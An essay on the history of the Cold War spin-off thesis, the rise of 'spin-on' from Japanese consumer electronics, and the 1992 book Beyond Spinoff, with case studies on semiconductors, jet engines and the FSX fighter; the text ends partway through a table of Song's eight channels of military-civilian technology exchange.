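# The Spin-off Thesis and the Argument of Beyond Spinoff (1992)

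## The Cold War belief that military research feeds civilian industry

Spin-off is the civilian use of a technology that armed forces first developed or bought. During the Cold War, many American officials, officers and executives believed that military research and procurement reliably strengthened civilian industry at little or no extra cost. This belief is known as the spin-off thesis. In the 1992 book *Beyond Spinoff*, John Alic, Lewis Branscomb, Harvey Brooks, Ashton Carter and Gerald Epstein argued that the thesis misdescribed how technology moves and was a poor basis for policy. By then, some analysts were more interested in the opposite flow, from consumer electronics into weapons.

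Procurement means the government's purchase of finished goods, as distinct from its payments for research and development (R&D). Some of the best evidence for the thesis concerns procurement and has little to do with military research. A prime contractor is a company that contracts directly with the military for a whole system, such as a bomber, and buys parts from subcontractors. Dual-use technology has both military and commercial applications. Matsumura (2001), a Japanese-language history of the dual-use concept in the United States, traces an early version of the term to export control. In the late 1940s the US government asked its allies to keep "dual-utility" goods, including radio equipment and materials for building roads and railways, from the Soviet bloc. For decades afterwards, dual use was mainly an issue of export control.

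The thesis developed when the public research budget was very large. The government paid for 19 percent of American R&D in 1938 and 66 percent in the 1960s, according to figures Matsumura takes from *Beyond Spinoff*. Military work alone accounted for more than half of the country's R&D spending in 1960 and still about 24 percent in 1975.

### From "fallout" to "spinoff"

The first examples of military research feeding civilian industry came from the Second World War: jet engines, radar, electronic computers and atomic energy. *Swords and Plowshares* (1959), an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, confidently argued that military research had such benefits. It began with canned food, which came out of a 12,000-franc prize offered by Napoleon, then moved on to frozen dinners for bomber crews and the aerosol can. Its stronger example was the computer. The Army had paid $400,000 for an electronic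 machine to calculate firing tables, which was complete by 1946. Thirteen years later, the computers sold or rented in a single year were worth nearly half a billion dollars.

The article also names some defenders of the thesis. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy thought it "quite obvious" that civilians would gain a great deal from a new military program of materials research in universities. Frank Pace, a former Secretary of the Army and federal budget director who had become president of the prime contractor General Dynamics, argued that military money sped up research. Scientists would have developed nuclear fusion without it, he said, but would have needed fifty years to get as far as they had come in ten. Analysts at the Operations Research Office of Johns Hopkins University made the strongest claim, that a dollar of military R&D frequently yields at least as much civilian benefit as a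 dollar of civilian R&D.

The magazine's claim is much easier to defend than the Johns Hopkins claim. The magazine's writer conceded that nobody could justify extra defense spending on purely economic grounds, but argued that a large defense budget was coming anyway, so the public should subtract the civilian benefits when judging its cost. On that reasoning, any civilian benefit counts, even if civilian research would have produced more. The Johns Hopkins claim requires comparing the returns on military and civilian research spending. A list of successes isn't enough for that comparison, because it omits military projects that led nowhere and civilian projects that nobody funded.

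The magazine's word was "fallout", and a writer for *Time* was still using it in the 1960s for the commercial products of space research. Merriam-Webster's *Spin-off* entry dates the noun to 1950. Dictionary.com's *spin off* entry dates it to 1945–50 and explains the image as a spinning body throwing things outward. Neither date shows when the word was first applied to weapons research, because "spin-off" also means distributing a subsidiary's shares to the parent company's stockholders. The word was established in the technology debate by May 1967, when Richard Carpenter and his colleagues listed "spinoff applications" among the possible benefits of federal research in the Library of Congress's *Policy Planning for Technology Transfer* (1967), a report for a Senate subcommittee. NASA, the civilian space agency, made *Spinoff* the title of an annual publication in 1976.

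Researchers who looked for these benefits in the 1960s found them harder to trace than the magazine articles implied. With a NASA grant, Gilmore, Marts and colleagues (1963) surveyed civilian uses of missile and space work in *The Commercial Application of Missile/Space Technology, Parts 1 and 2*. Richard Brenneman, a NASA official, summarized their findings in NASA's *Transforming and Using Space-Research Knowledge* (1964). The team identified about 33 fields of technology that had benefited, mostly through the transfer of know-how. Transfers of products had "not been significant", so the researchers thought the word "by-product" misleading. They also expected most of the transfer to come later, which could not be tested in 1963.

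Carpenter wrote more bluntly that moving technology from military and space programs into commerce was "intrinsically inefficient" compared with research that industry sponsors for a specific purpose, and that private gains were possible only because the federal investment was so large. The Defense Department made no special effort to pass on its results, relying on its patent policy to give contractors a motive. Security and administrative restrictions on its reports kept about a third of all federally controlled technology out of the ordinary retrieval systems. Carpenter still wanted the federal government to do more to transfer technology. So did Harvey Brooks, a Harvard dean whom he quoted and who would help write *Beyond Spinoff* a quarter of a century later. Brooks had called for federal agencies to shape their research with the civilian economy in mind.

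### How military money could reach civilian firms

People arguing about spin-off often conflated several processes. The economist C. R. Neu complained that proponents of defense spending seldom specified how it would produce gains, that opponents were no more precise, and that the debate had acquired "a mildly theological quality". In *Defense Spending and the Civilian Economy*, a study for the research institute RAND, Neu (1990) tried to separate these processes, four of which matter most for the thesis.

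A laboratory working on a missile can find a better alloy or a way to weld two metals, which a civilian manufacturer then adopts. Public funding for research has a respectable economic justification, because a firm that can't keep the full benefit of its own discoveries will do less research than would be best for society. But a civilian firm can use a military result only if secrecy rules allow the result to reach it and someone there recognizes what it is good for.

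Early military orders can pay for the production experience that lowers costs, even if the military did not pay for the invention. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant proportion each time cumulative output doubles. If it falls 20 percent per doubling, the thousandth unit costs about 11 percent as much as the first. Somebody has to buy the expensive early units, and armed forces that badly need a lighter or more reliable part care less about price than most customers do.

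Military and civilian products sometimes share enough of a design to spread the cost of engineering and tools over both. The saving lasts only while military and civilian customers want similar things. Neu warned that when their needs differ, a dominant military customer may draw firms toward products that don't suit civilian buyers.

Engineers and technicians trained on defense projects can also take their skills to civilian employers, who benefit without paying for the training. Neu classed this human capital among the "leftovers" of defense spending and thought it perhaps the most important of them. The size of the gain depends on what those people would have learned elsewhere.

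### Semiconductors

Defenders of the thesis most often cited semiconductors, a case that shows how differently these processes can perform within one industry. The inventions came from companies. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, produced the transistor in 1947 while looking for better switches and amplifiers for telephone calls. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND history of government's role in the industry, notes that the Bell System was a big enough customer to justify the research by itself. Bell's managers feared that the military would classify the device, so they kept it from the services until a week before the public announcement.

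The armed forces wanted smaller and more reliable electronics. A 1952 study found that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of problems with vacuum tubes. Each service backed its own remedy. The Navy spent about $5 million on a project called Tinkertoy, which worked but was obsolete by the time it ended. The Army spent $26 million on "micromodules" between 1957 and 1963, mainly at the electronics company RCA. The Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", in which a solid block of material would perform the function of a circuit without having a separate part for each of the circuit's components.

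None of these programs produced the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby demonstrated a working version at Texas Instruments in 1958, without government funding. The following year, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent on a version suited to mass production. Slomovic quotes a 1977 study in which Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers found that "substantially none" of the major semiconductor innovations had resulted directly from defense-sponsored projects.

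Military officers claimed a larger role than this. In the foreword to an Air Force Systems Command account of the integrated circuit, General Bernard Schriever described a major scientific advance, made at considerable risk, with a solution that the Air Force had proposed despite critics. His claim has some merit, since Kilby knew of the government's interest and Texas Instruments apparently had only military customers in mind. The prospect of military sales can lead a company to invent something even when the military doesn't fund the research. The integrated circuit is therefore a fairly good example of a demanding buyer's influence, but a poor example of military research spreading to civilian industry.

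The government's early purchases of semiconductors are well documented. In the middle and late 1950s, military customers paid roughly twice as much per device as private ones. In 1956 the Army's Signal Corps committed $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve firms. The firms supplied the plant and equipment themselves. Private buyers doubted the integrated circuit at first, and IBM decided against it for its System/360 computers. But in 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the guidance computer of its Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. These orders brought producers money, experience and detailed complaints from users. Government buyers also insisted on a second source for each part, which spread know-how between companies.

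Slomovic reproduces the sales figures behind the percentages that writers on spin-off usually quote:

| Year | Integrated circuits shipped to federal government ($ million) | Shipped to all other customers, by subtraction ($ million) | Government share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
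| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government column covers NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Aviation Agency as well as the Defense Department. Writers often call it the military share, which is not quite accurate, since it includes civilian programs such as Apollo. The government figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates by the economist John Tilton, and the famous 100 percent is a share of a total of only $4 million.

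The share fell while government purchases were rising almost thirtyfold. Sales to everyone else went from nothing to $197 million in six years, as believers in learning through early orders would have predicted. Prices fell too. Tilton put the average price of an integrated circuit at $50 in 1962 and $2.33 in 1968, and by November 1965 a simple Fairchild logic circuit cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). Learning from military orders doesn't explain the whole drop. Manufacturers were fitting more components on each chip for their own reasons, and Fairchild had begun to price some circuits below cost to win commercial customers.

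Matsumura gives a government share of 10 percent for 1978, a figure he takes from the defense critic Robert DeGrasse. It is consistent with the official figures for semiconductors of all kinds, of which the government bought 10 percent in 1976 and 12 percent in 1977. The government's share in that series peaked at 48 percent in 1960, so even then private customers were buying more than half. The military opened the market for integrated circuits, probably some years earlier than it would otherwise have opened, but had much less to do with the market's later size.

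### Jet engines and the Boeing 707

The American jet engine began as a military product. In 1942 General Electric ran the country's first one, built from a British design to power a fighter. Later engines ran so hot that they required an elaborate search for alloys that would make dependable turbine blades, and the Air Force had reason to pay for that search long before any airline did. Pratt & Whitney then developed the J57 engine for the B-52 bomber and other military aircraft. A civilian version powered the first Boeing 707s, which entered service with Pan American in October 1958, and the first Douglas DC-8s a year later, so both companies benefited from the engine work.

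The argument that military work helped airliner makers starts with the airframe. In 1952 Boeing committed about $16 million of its own money to a jet prototype that could lead to either a military tanker or an airliner. The prototype flew in July 1954. The Air Force ordered its first tankers within weeks and eventually bought more than 700 of them, designated KC-135. Supporters of the argument stress Boeing's experience with swept-wing bombers and the early tanker order, which gave the company income and production practice while airlines were still hesitating to buy jets.

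Other evidence weighs against the spin-off thesis. Boeing's tanker and airliner designs quickly diverged because airlines wanted a wider cabin, and Boeing had to pay for new tooling to provide it. Douglas had no tanker order and still built a competitive jet. Convair, a division of Pace's General Dynamics, had extensive military experience, including the B-58 supersonic bomber, and used a civilian version of the B-58's engine in its own airliner. That experience evidently did not teach Convair what airlines would buy. General Dynamics lost more than $400 million on Convair's jetliners, one of the largest losses any company had suffered up to that time.

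The record indicates that civil aviation gained a large and fairly general benefit from military engines, and a smaller one from shared airframe design. The airframe benefit depended on timing and on Boeing's willingness to spend its own money where the military and civilian designs diverged.

### ARPANET and GPS

People who defend the spin-off thesis today usually begin with the internet and satellite navigation, examples that were not available for most of the Cold War. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency connected the first sites of its computer network, ARPANET, in 1969, so that researchers working under its contracts could share expensive computers. Universities and laboratories used the network and its successors through the 1980s, but commercial traffic became common only in the 1990s, after the World Wide Web appeared and the government lifted its restrictions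 on business use.

The Global Positioning System (GPS) has a similar history. The Defense Department approved the program in 1973 to help its forces navigate accurately and aim weapons, and launched the first satellite in 1978. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians access to the signal. Surveyors were early users. The full system began operating in 1995, and the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000.

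Lags this long are fairly common. Quartz's *Everyday inventions that started in war* notes that several of the inventions on its list took decades to reach civilian users. ARPANET and GPS show that a military project can eventually have enormous civilian benefits, but according to the spin-off thesis, such benefits were reliable. The eventual benefits were also little help in a 1970s budget debate, because an official in 1975 could not tell these two programs from the many that would never have any.

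### Diverted engineers

Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, thought military research harmed civilian industry rather than helping it. His piece "Military Emphasis Blamed for State of Economy" appears in a collection of essays on the military budget by Melman, McCarthy and colleagues, and he developed the argument in *Our Depleted Society* (1965) and *The Permanent War Economy* (1974). He argued that the country had a limited number of good engineers and limited capital, so an engineer designing missiles was unavailable to design machine tools. Over twenty years, the civilian industries that went without would fall behind foreign competitors. Melman also argued that because prime contractors usually recovered their costs plus a profit, their managers had little reason to hold costs down and picked up habits that would ruin a firm in an ordinary market.

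Others shared his view. In the early 1960s, leading scientists told a Senate committee that space and military programs were drawing too much money and manpower away from civilian products, according to *Time*'s *Aiming at the Market Instead of the Moon*. Business executives were sharply divided on the question. *Disarmament and the Prospects of American Capitalism*, an article in *Dissent*, pointed out that economic growth had lagged since the early 1950s despite high and rising defense spending. It also noted that General Motors made only 2 percent of its 1960 sales to the military. Weapons work had moved to specialized firms, largely separate from the companies that made most civilian goods.

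The defenders' best reply was the one from 1959, that the country needed the weapons and so the engineers were not available for other work. They could add that private firms avoid some risky research however many engineers are free to do it. Neu accepted much of Melman's starting point. He reasoned that when the economy is near full employment, the defense budget roughly measures the civilian goods a country gives up, and spin-offs usually make up for only part of that loss. He found little systematic evidence, however, that defense work corrupts managers, and several large firms with both defense and civilian businesses worked hard to keep them apart. These findings somewhat weaken Melman's second charge, but the separation is also a problem for the spin-off thesis, because it keeps some useful engineering out of the civilian division along with the bad habits.

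Defense and space research shrank in the 1970s, which offered a rough test of whether military work had been crowding out civilian work. If it had, the decline should have released people and money. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing late in the decade said that American R&D had instead fallen by 27 percent relative to national output between 1964 and 1976, while it rose by more than 40 percent in Germany and 30 percent in Japan. Federal R&D spending had dropped by more than 16 percent in constant dollars over ten years, largely because of the defense and space cuts. Believers in federal research could take this as proof that private money does not automatically replace federal money. Melman's readers could answer that Germany and Japan spent little on weapons research. Matsumura writes that talk of the military's contribution to civilian industry all but disappeared as American industry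 struggled and Japanese firms gained ground in memory chips.

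## Japanese electronics in the 1980s and the first uses of "spin-on"

Between 1978 and 1986, Japanese companies' share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28 to 45 percent, while the American share fell from 54 to 43 percent. Vogel (1989), in *Japanese High Technology, Politics, and Power*, cited these figures in arguing that Japan had replaced the Soviet Union as America's most formidable rival in dual-use technology. By then a few analysts were using the term "spin-on" for the military use of a technology first developed for civilian markets.

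Japan's lead was far greater in memory chips than in the market as a whole. By 1986 its companies had 65 percent of the world market in metal-oxide-semiconductor memories, the standard kind. A year later they had about 70 percent of the market in dynamic random-access memories, which computers use as working memory. American companies concentrated on microprocessors and specialized chips, and experts disagreed about whether the Japanese were catching up in those too.

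Fairchild, the integrated-circuit pioneer, was up for sale by the late 1980s. The Japanese company Fujitsu wanted to buy it, but the U.S. government refused to approve the deal because Fairchild did important defense work. Japanese commentators noted with some irony that Fairchild already belonged to a French company, Schlumberger.

### What the Pentagon's advisers found

In November 1983 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Defense Department, toured Japan and listed 16 technologies of interest. They included chips made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon, fiber-optic communications, image and speech recognition, flat displays, ceramics for engines, composite materials and robotics. Nearly all were materials, components or methods of design and production, and none was a complete weapon. The task force also noticed that the United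 States had well-established policies for armaments cooperation with its NATO allies but no similar policies for Japan.

In 1987, a second task force compared American and Japanese semiconductors across about two dozen products, materials and manufacturing processes. It judged that Japan led in both silicon and non-silicon products and that the two countries were level in processing equipment. A materials science panel had reached more mixed conclusions the year before. It considered the United States ahead in depositing and etching thin films and in ion implantation, which changes the electrical properties of silicon by firing atoms into it. It considered Japan ahead in optical lithography, which prints the circuit pattern with light, and in several newer processes.

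An executive at a large American defense contractor gave Vogel an example of this. The Defense Department had made his company order a lithography machine from an American manufacturer, which never built it to specification at any price. His company eventually bought one from Hitachi, as it had originally planned.

The Pentagon sent further missions to Japan between 1984 and 1987, but Vogel counted only three official transfers of technology, and thought both governments had arranged them mainly to set a precedent. Two concerned shipyard work, and the third was the guidance system of the Keiko, a portable anti-aircraft missile, which the two governments approved for sale at about $700,000 in December 1986. The sale fell through after news broke that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that reportedly made its submarines quieter. Rubinstein (1987), in *Guidelines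 for Increase of U.S.-Japanese Defense Technology Cooperation*, partly blamed bureaucratic problems in both countries for the slow progress of joint projects. An American official at the Tokyo embassy mainly blamed American companies, which he found inexplicably uninterested.

Ordinary trade was much more effective. American weapons already depended heavily on Japanese components, especially memory chips, because contractors bought them like any other customer.

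### Why commercial electronics got ahead

American and Japanese chipmakers introduced a new generation of devices every two or three years, whereas most military systems evolved over five to fifteen years. Designers had to choose a weapon's parts long before it reached the field. As a result, most American military systems in the late 1980s used devices that were five to seven years, or roughly two or three generations, out of date.

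The commercial market was also much larger, so companies had more profit to spend on research. Customers reported faults quickly, and firms that didn't fix them lost business to rivals, so manufacturers made many small improvements in production. Unit costs also fell as production grew, as they had with early military orders in the 1960s, but commercial volumes were far larger.

In a 1989 lecture in Tokyo, Lewis Branscomb, who later co-wrote *Beyond Spinoff*, described how Japanese consumer electronics firms used this production volume. Branscomb (1990) explained in *Dual-Use Technologies* that in the traditional military pattern, a new technology first appears in an expensive product with unique capabilities, made in small numbers, and cheaper, simpler versions follow. The Japanese firms started with an inexpensive consumer product and made the technology more sophisticated as they moved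 into more demanding markets. Branscomb called this "trickle-up". Carbon-fiber composites are a good example. Americans first developed them for military aircraft, while the Japanese developed them for fishing rods and golf clubs.

Soldiers need equipment that can withstand shock, heat and sometimes radiation, and for a long time this was a good reason to keep military electronics separate from commercial ones. A 1986 Defense Science Board report weakened that case. The board judged that commercial computers, radios and displays were as durable in harsh environments as their military equivalents and more reliable. They were also two to ten times cheaper and five times faster to acquire. The board compared commercial with military electronics regardless of where they were made, and the gap would have existed even if every commercial chip had been American. But Japan's success meant that the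 gap also raised the question of dependence on foreign suppliers.

In 1986 Japan spent 66 billion yen on defense R&D, less than 1 percent of its national R&D total, while the United States spent the equivalent of 5.7 trillion yen, about 29 percent of its total. The Japanese government did support civilian research. For example, it paid about a third of the cost of a joint laboratory for optoelectronics, which covers devices that convert between light and electrical signals. Japanese firms went from an inferior position in such devices to near domination of the market in little more than the six years the laboratory existed, though Vogel gave the laboratory only part of the credit.

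These figures are consistent with Seymour Melman's argument that weapons research drained civilian industry, but they don't prove it. Branscomb thought that military spending probably helped some American industries and hurt others. He said that people who disagreed about its effects generally agreed that low savings, inattention to exports and neglect of manufacturing quality mattered more.

### Bridge paint and video cameras

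Vogel drew up a table of Japanese civilian technologies with military uses. Some of the uses were hypothetical, but he did not systematically mark which, so the last column below is an inference based on whether he named an actual military product or only a kind of use.

| Civilian technology | Maker | Military use | Status in 1989 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar-absorbing ferrite paint for bridges | TDK | Stealth aircraft | Possible |
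| Carbon-fiber composite material | Toray | XT-4 training aircraft | Actual |
| Silicon-on-sapphire microchip | Toshiba | Electronics able to survive nuclear blasts | Possible |
| Light sensor for video cameras | Sanyo | Missile guidance | Possible |
| Radar to warn drivers of a collision | Fujitsu | Aircraft landing and guidance | Possible |
| Satellite ground receiver | NEC | Military receiver | Unclear |
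| BK 117 helicopter | Kawasaki | Carrying anti-tank missiles | Possible |

The composite material is the only clear case of actual use in the table, since Kawasaki delivered its first production trainers in 1988. A bridge paint that absorbs radar is very different from a combat aircraft coating, which also has to be light and stay on at high speed.

The video-camera sensor was a better prospect. Engineers working on the Keiko missile took an image sensor from an industrial television camera designed for low light and combined it with an infrared sensor. Alexander (1993), in *Of Tanks and Toyotas*, a RAND study for the U.S. Air Force, called this a "classic case of spin-on". But the engineers had trouble aligning the two sensors and writing software that could handle the light at dawn and dusk. Development began in 1977, and the missile was not due to enter service until 1992.

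American companies were trying something similar with computers. The Pentagon was urging the armed services to buy commercial off-the-shelf goods, meaning civilian products that need little or no change. When Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new model of its VAX computer, the defense contractor Raytheon simultaneously announced a toughened military version with the same architecture. Branscomb told his Tokyo audience that this version cost only about 30 percent more than the civilian machine, whereas a computer developed specially for the military might cost ten times as much. The Raytheon version still sold poorly, because the services were slow to change how they bought equipment.

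### Who first called it "spin-on"

The earliest confirmed use of "spin-on" in this sense is in Vogel's March 1989 study. He predicted that commercial-to-military "spin-ons" would boom while spin-offs declined. He put the word in quotation marks and did not define it, which suggests that he didn't think he had coined it.

In a footnote, Vogel referred readers to Richard Samuels and Benjamin Whipple on Japanese "spin-on" technologies. Their work on the aircraft industry had circulated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as Samuels and Whipple (1988), in *Defense production and industrial development*. It is unclear from the footnote who coined the word, since Vogel may have been applying his own label to their subject. Samuels had also commented on a draft of Vogel's study, so either could have picked up the word from the other.

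The idea was current in Japan before then. In a 1987 survey, the Mitsubishi Research Institute expected progress in "commercial-led R&D for military application". In February 1988 the magazine *Business Tokyo* quoted an executive in NEC's defense division as saying that Japanese firms were turning civilian technologies to military uses and rarely did the reverse. Neither used the word "spin-on", and no earlier Japanese use is known.

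Branscomb defined "spin-on" in his 1989 lecture, which the Engineering Academy of Japan printed in January 1990. He said spin-off means a military object put to civilian use, and spin-on is the reverse, "a civil technology being used in a military way". He used both terms only for finished goods. He used "technology transfer" for the movement of tools and manufacturing processes between the two sectors, "technology sharing" for cases where the same engineers developed them for both, and "technology diffusion" for the spread of public scientific knowledge.

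Other writers used "spin-on" more loosely, for skills and production methods as well as products. Estimates of how common spin-on is therefore depend on the definition. Branscomb, who used a narrow definition, thought the direct link between finished military and civilian products was among the weakest in the American system.

Jay Stowsky, at Berkeley, used the contrast as the title of a paper, *From Spin-Off to Spin-On*. The 2005 date on the university's online copy comes from the repository and doesn't help to date the word. All these early uses in English come from a small academic circle. Vogel and Stowsky wrote for the same Berkeley research group, and its co-director John Zysman co-edited the book in which Samuels and Whipple published their study.

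Samuels and David Friedman proposed the term "spin-away" at a conference in April 1992. In *How to Succeed without Really Flying*, Friedman and Samuels (1993) argued that it might describe the United States more accurately than "spin-off". Prime contractors there had responded to secrecy rules and military demands by developing their own methods of design, production and management, which made it harder to exchange technology with civilian firms, or even with their own civilian divisions. Japanese companies often did military and civilian work in the same factory. A survey in the 1960s found that they used more than 80 percent of their military production equipment to make civilian products as well.

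Company figures seem to support this contrast, but they disagree about American firms. Alexander reported that each of Japan's ten largest defense contractors made less than 30 percent of its sales to the military, while the typical large American contractor made about 80 percent. Branscomb set aside four specialized American firms and found that the next 15 large prime contractors earned an average of 92.7 percent of their revenue from commercial products. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each figure counts. According to Friedman and Samuels, the survey behind the 80 percent figure counted corporate divisions as well as whole companies. IBM earned only 2.7 percent of its revenue from its federal division, but that division did only government work. Many American defense contractors therefore belonged to largely civilian companies, where barriers separated the military and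 civilian divisions.

### Good components and expensive weapons

Some people expected Japan's strength in electronics to carry over to weapons as a whole. Takeshi Abe, a managing director of Mitsubishi Electric, said that because defense now depended so much on electronics, Japan was ready to build weapons "even better than those made in the U.S.A." Vogel was more careful, writing that the United States was a full generation (five years or more) ahead in most weapon systems. A senior Japanese defense official told him that Japan was comparable in radar, electronic systems and anti-ship missiles, but far behind in advanced fighters, jet engines and torpedoes.

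Alexander was harsher, finding that Japanese aircraft, missiles and armored vehicles were up to ten years behind comparable foreign systems, and that developing and making a weapon in Japan often cost up to three times as much as importing one. The first Japanese air-to-air missile, which entered production in 1969, resembled American Sidewinders from more than a decade earlier and cost over four times as much. The planned Type 90 tank had an estimated cost of one billion yen, or $5 million to $7 million, while the comparable American M1 cost $2.2 million.

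The high prices may have had causes other than poor engineering. The armed forces bought few of each weapon, and Japan did not allow companies to export them. The government also deliberately stretched out production to keep factories and skilled workers available for an emergency. Alexander calculated that an order of 1,000 tanks would have cut the cost of each Type 90 by about a third, but that it would still have been well above the American price. He also warned that Japanese figures might include research and tooling that American accountants record separately.

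The performance gap had more to do with system integration, the work of combining many parts into something that does its job in combat. A phased-array radar, for example, steers its beam electronically using many small elements, whereas an ordinary radar physically turns its antenna. A company that is good at semiconductors can make excellent elements, but to write the software that controls them, its engineers need to know how many targets the radar is likely to face, how far away the pilot will fire a missile, and how an enemy will try to jam the signal. American engineers could draw on decades of wars and realistic exercises. One Japanese missile company told Alexander that its military customer had not supplied detailed scenarios for using the weapon, so the company had to make up its own from public information.

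Japan's space agency found a similar division of strengths when it investigated failures in its satellites and guidance systems. American components had failed because they were carelessly made, while Japanese ones had failed because their designers didn't know the conditions in which they would operate, and some ran at excessive currents. Likewise, Mitsubishi Electric's version of an American fighter radar reportedly ran for an average of 40 hours between failures, compared with eight for the original, though perhaps under easier conditions. Mitsubishi made the radar under license, so its achievement was in production rather than design.

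Some of Alexander's harshest evidence came from American industry specialists, whom he called knowledgeable but "perhaps biased". His conclusions are compatible with the case for spin-on, because he agreed that civilian technology was the main strength of Japan's defense industry and his evidence counts mainly against predictions like Abe's.

Friedman and Samuels studied the same aircraft industry and judged it a success. They argued that Japanese officials and companies cared less about the price and performance of a particular aircraft than about acquiring foreign know-how and spreading it through the economy. They found, for example, that automated machining developed for other industries had improved the production of aircraft parts, and that aerospace work had supplied materials for trains and buses. The spread of know-how is a reasonable standard for judging industrial policy, but it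 is of little help to an air force that needs a good aircraft at a price it can afford. Alexander doubted that even the commercial benefits had been large enough to justify the cost.

### The FSX fighter

Japanese companies and defense officials wanted to design their country's next attack fighter, the FSX, at home. American analysts estimated that this would cost $12 billion, compared with $3 billion for buying American F-16s. Under American pressure, Japan agreed in November 1988 to develop what GAO, the congressional audit agency, described as a significantly modified version of the F-16.

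Early in 1989, officials in the Commerce Department and the U.S. Trade Representative's office urged President Bush to review the deal. Opponents applied the spin-off thesis to Japan, warning that it would use the American technology to build a civil aerospace industry and compete with companies such as Boeing. The Heritage Foundation's *A Cautious Green Light for the U.S.-Japan Fighter Deal* replied briefly that the F-16 was 1970s technology with no relevance to civilian jet transports.

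Japan's own record did little to support the opponents' argument. The government had promoted aviation since 1954, partly in the hope of spin-offs, and Japanese firms had built several generations of military aircraft. Their one major airliner, the YS-11, failed commercially. Production ended in 1973, and the government wrote off more than $100 million in loans. The military still bought over 80 percent of the industry's output.

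Japanese firms saw the FSX as a chance to try out their civilian electronics. They planned to build its computer from commercial models with off-the-shelf memory chips, but would have to shrink and repackage it and add a dedicated cooling system. Accounts of the aircraft's radar differ sharply. Vogel reported that Mitsubishi Electric was three or four years ahead of its American competitors, because it had already tested prototypes in flight. Alexander's sources said that the radar's semiconductors were about one generation behind the best American ones, and several specialists doubted that the radar would work properly in an operational aircraft. The estimated cost of developing the aircraft rose from 165 billion yen in 1985 to 310 billion in 1991.

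The aircraft turned out better than Alexander had expected. In *Troubled Partnership*, a later RAND book, Lorell judged that it had become a world-class fighter, developed largely by Japanese industry. Alexander had thought that Japanese engineers lacked practice in integrating complex weapons, not the inherent ability to do it, and wrote that "the antidote to inexperience is experience".

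## The argument of Beyond Spinoff (1992)

*Beyond Spinoff* came out in April 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Four of its five authors worked at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. Lewis Branscomb had been chief scientist of IBM, and Harvey Brooks had been Harvard's dean of engineering. Ashton Carter directed the Center for Science and International Affairs, and Gerald Epstein ran Harvard's research project on dual-use technologies. The fifth, John Alic, was a senior associate at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

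The American Prospect reviewed the book at length, and an Air Force colonel, Bailey (1993), in *Dual Use Technology*, drew on it for a study of Pentagon policy. As they present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most advanced technology has several uses. Microchips go into missile guidance systems, toys, cars and the machines that make microchips.
2. Companies compete mainly by making constant small improvements to products they already sell, and only occasionally through breakthroughs.
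3. Technology rarely moves from a military project to a commercial product without further money and effort.
4. The Defense Department did help to build several civilian industries, but often deliberately, by supporting general-purpose technology and paying for early production.
5. By 1992 foreign competitors were much stronger and the defense budget was shrinking. The department could no longer carry civilian industry, or even keep its own weapons up to date without commercial technology.
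6. The government therefore needs a policy that supports civilian technology openly and lets the military draw on it.

The claim about multiple uses is true but proves little by itself. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996) points out that a product can have both military and civilian uses and still sell in only one sector because of its cost, its performance or regulations. The claim about small improvements matters more because, if it is right, even a steady supply of military breakthroughs would not have helped American chipmakers much against Japanese rivals who were better at manufacturing.

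### Automatic, free and one-way

A few months before the book appeared, Branscomb (1991) explained in *America's Emerging Technology Policy* why the spin-off thesis had appealed to politicians. They assumed that spin-off was "automatic and cost-free". If so, the government could take credit for helping industry without choosing which companies or technologies to support, and business leaders who hated industrial policy had nothing to object to.

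Branscomb replied that spin-off had never been automatic or free. He wrote that most of the successes came soon after the Second World War, when American military R&D dwarfed commercial R&D. American military R&D still made up a third of all R&D in the OECD countries in 1960, but its share had fallen to one seventh by 1991.

The thesis also assumed that technology flowed in one direction. Bailey noted that the book's definition of dual-use technology does not specify which sector develops a technology first, and the two sectors may develop it together.

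The microwave oven is a good test of the first two assumptions, because Branscomb considered it one of the best examples of spin-off. In his 1989 Tokyo lecture, he said that Raytheon had finished the war with 15,000 employees, all on military work that was about to end. One of its engineers was responsible for burning in magnetrons, the tubes that generate microwaves for radar. He understood how they heated whatever absorbed their output, and began to think about uses for that heat.

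Raytheon first sold small numbers of expensive microwave ovens to restaurants. Its managers knew nothing about selling to households, so the company merged with Amana, a successful refrigerator maker. A magnetron then cost $135, but a consumer oven could succeed only if the tube cost $30. Raytheon subsidized the difference at first. The investment took about 15 years to earn a commercial profit.

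Song (1992), a Korean policy researcher, adds in *From "Spin-off" to "Dual-Use"* that Raytheon had to redesign the magnetron for easier manufacture, cut its cost to about a fifth, and develop shielding to keep the microwaves inside the oven. The military had paid to develop the magnetron, which benefited Raytheon substantially. But the company paid for nearly all the work of turning it into a kitchen appliance, and might not have done so if its military orders had continued.

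### Eight channels

Direct conversion of this kind is only one way the military and civilian sectors affect each other. Song listed eight, and several of his examples match Branscomb's. But he does not name *Beyond Spinoff* in the text, so the list is best credited to him alone.

| Channel | How it works | Song's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct conversion | A firm turns a military product into a commercial one | Microwave oven |
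| Procurement | Military orders, or competition for them, pay for learning | Early chips and supercomputers |
| Joint development | Firms develop a technology for both uses at once | Jet engines; light-water reactors for submarines and power stations |
| Shared infrastructure | Civilian firms use what government programs have built | Launch and tracking facilities for communications satellites |
| Engineering tools | The government pays for design methods that industry adopts | NASA's software for structural analysis |
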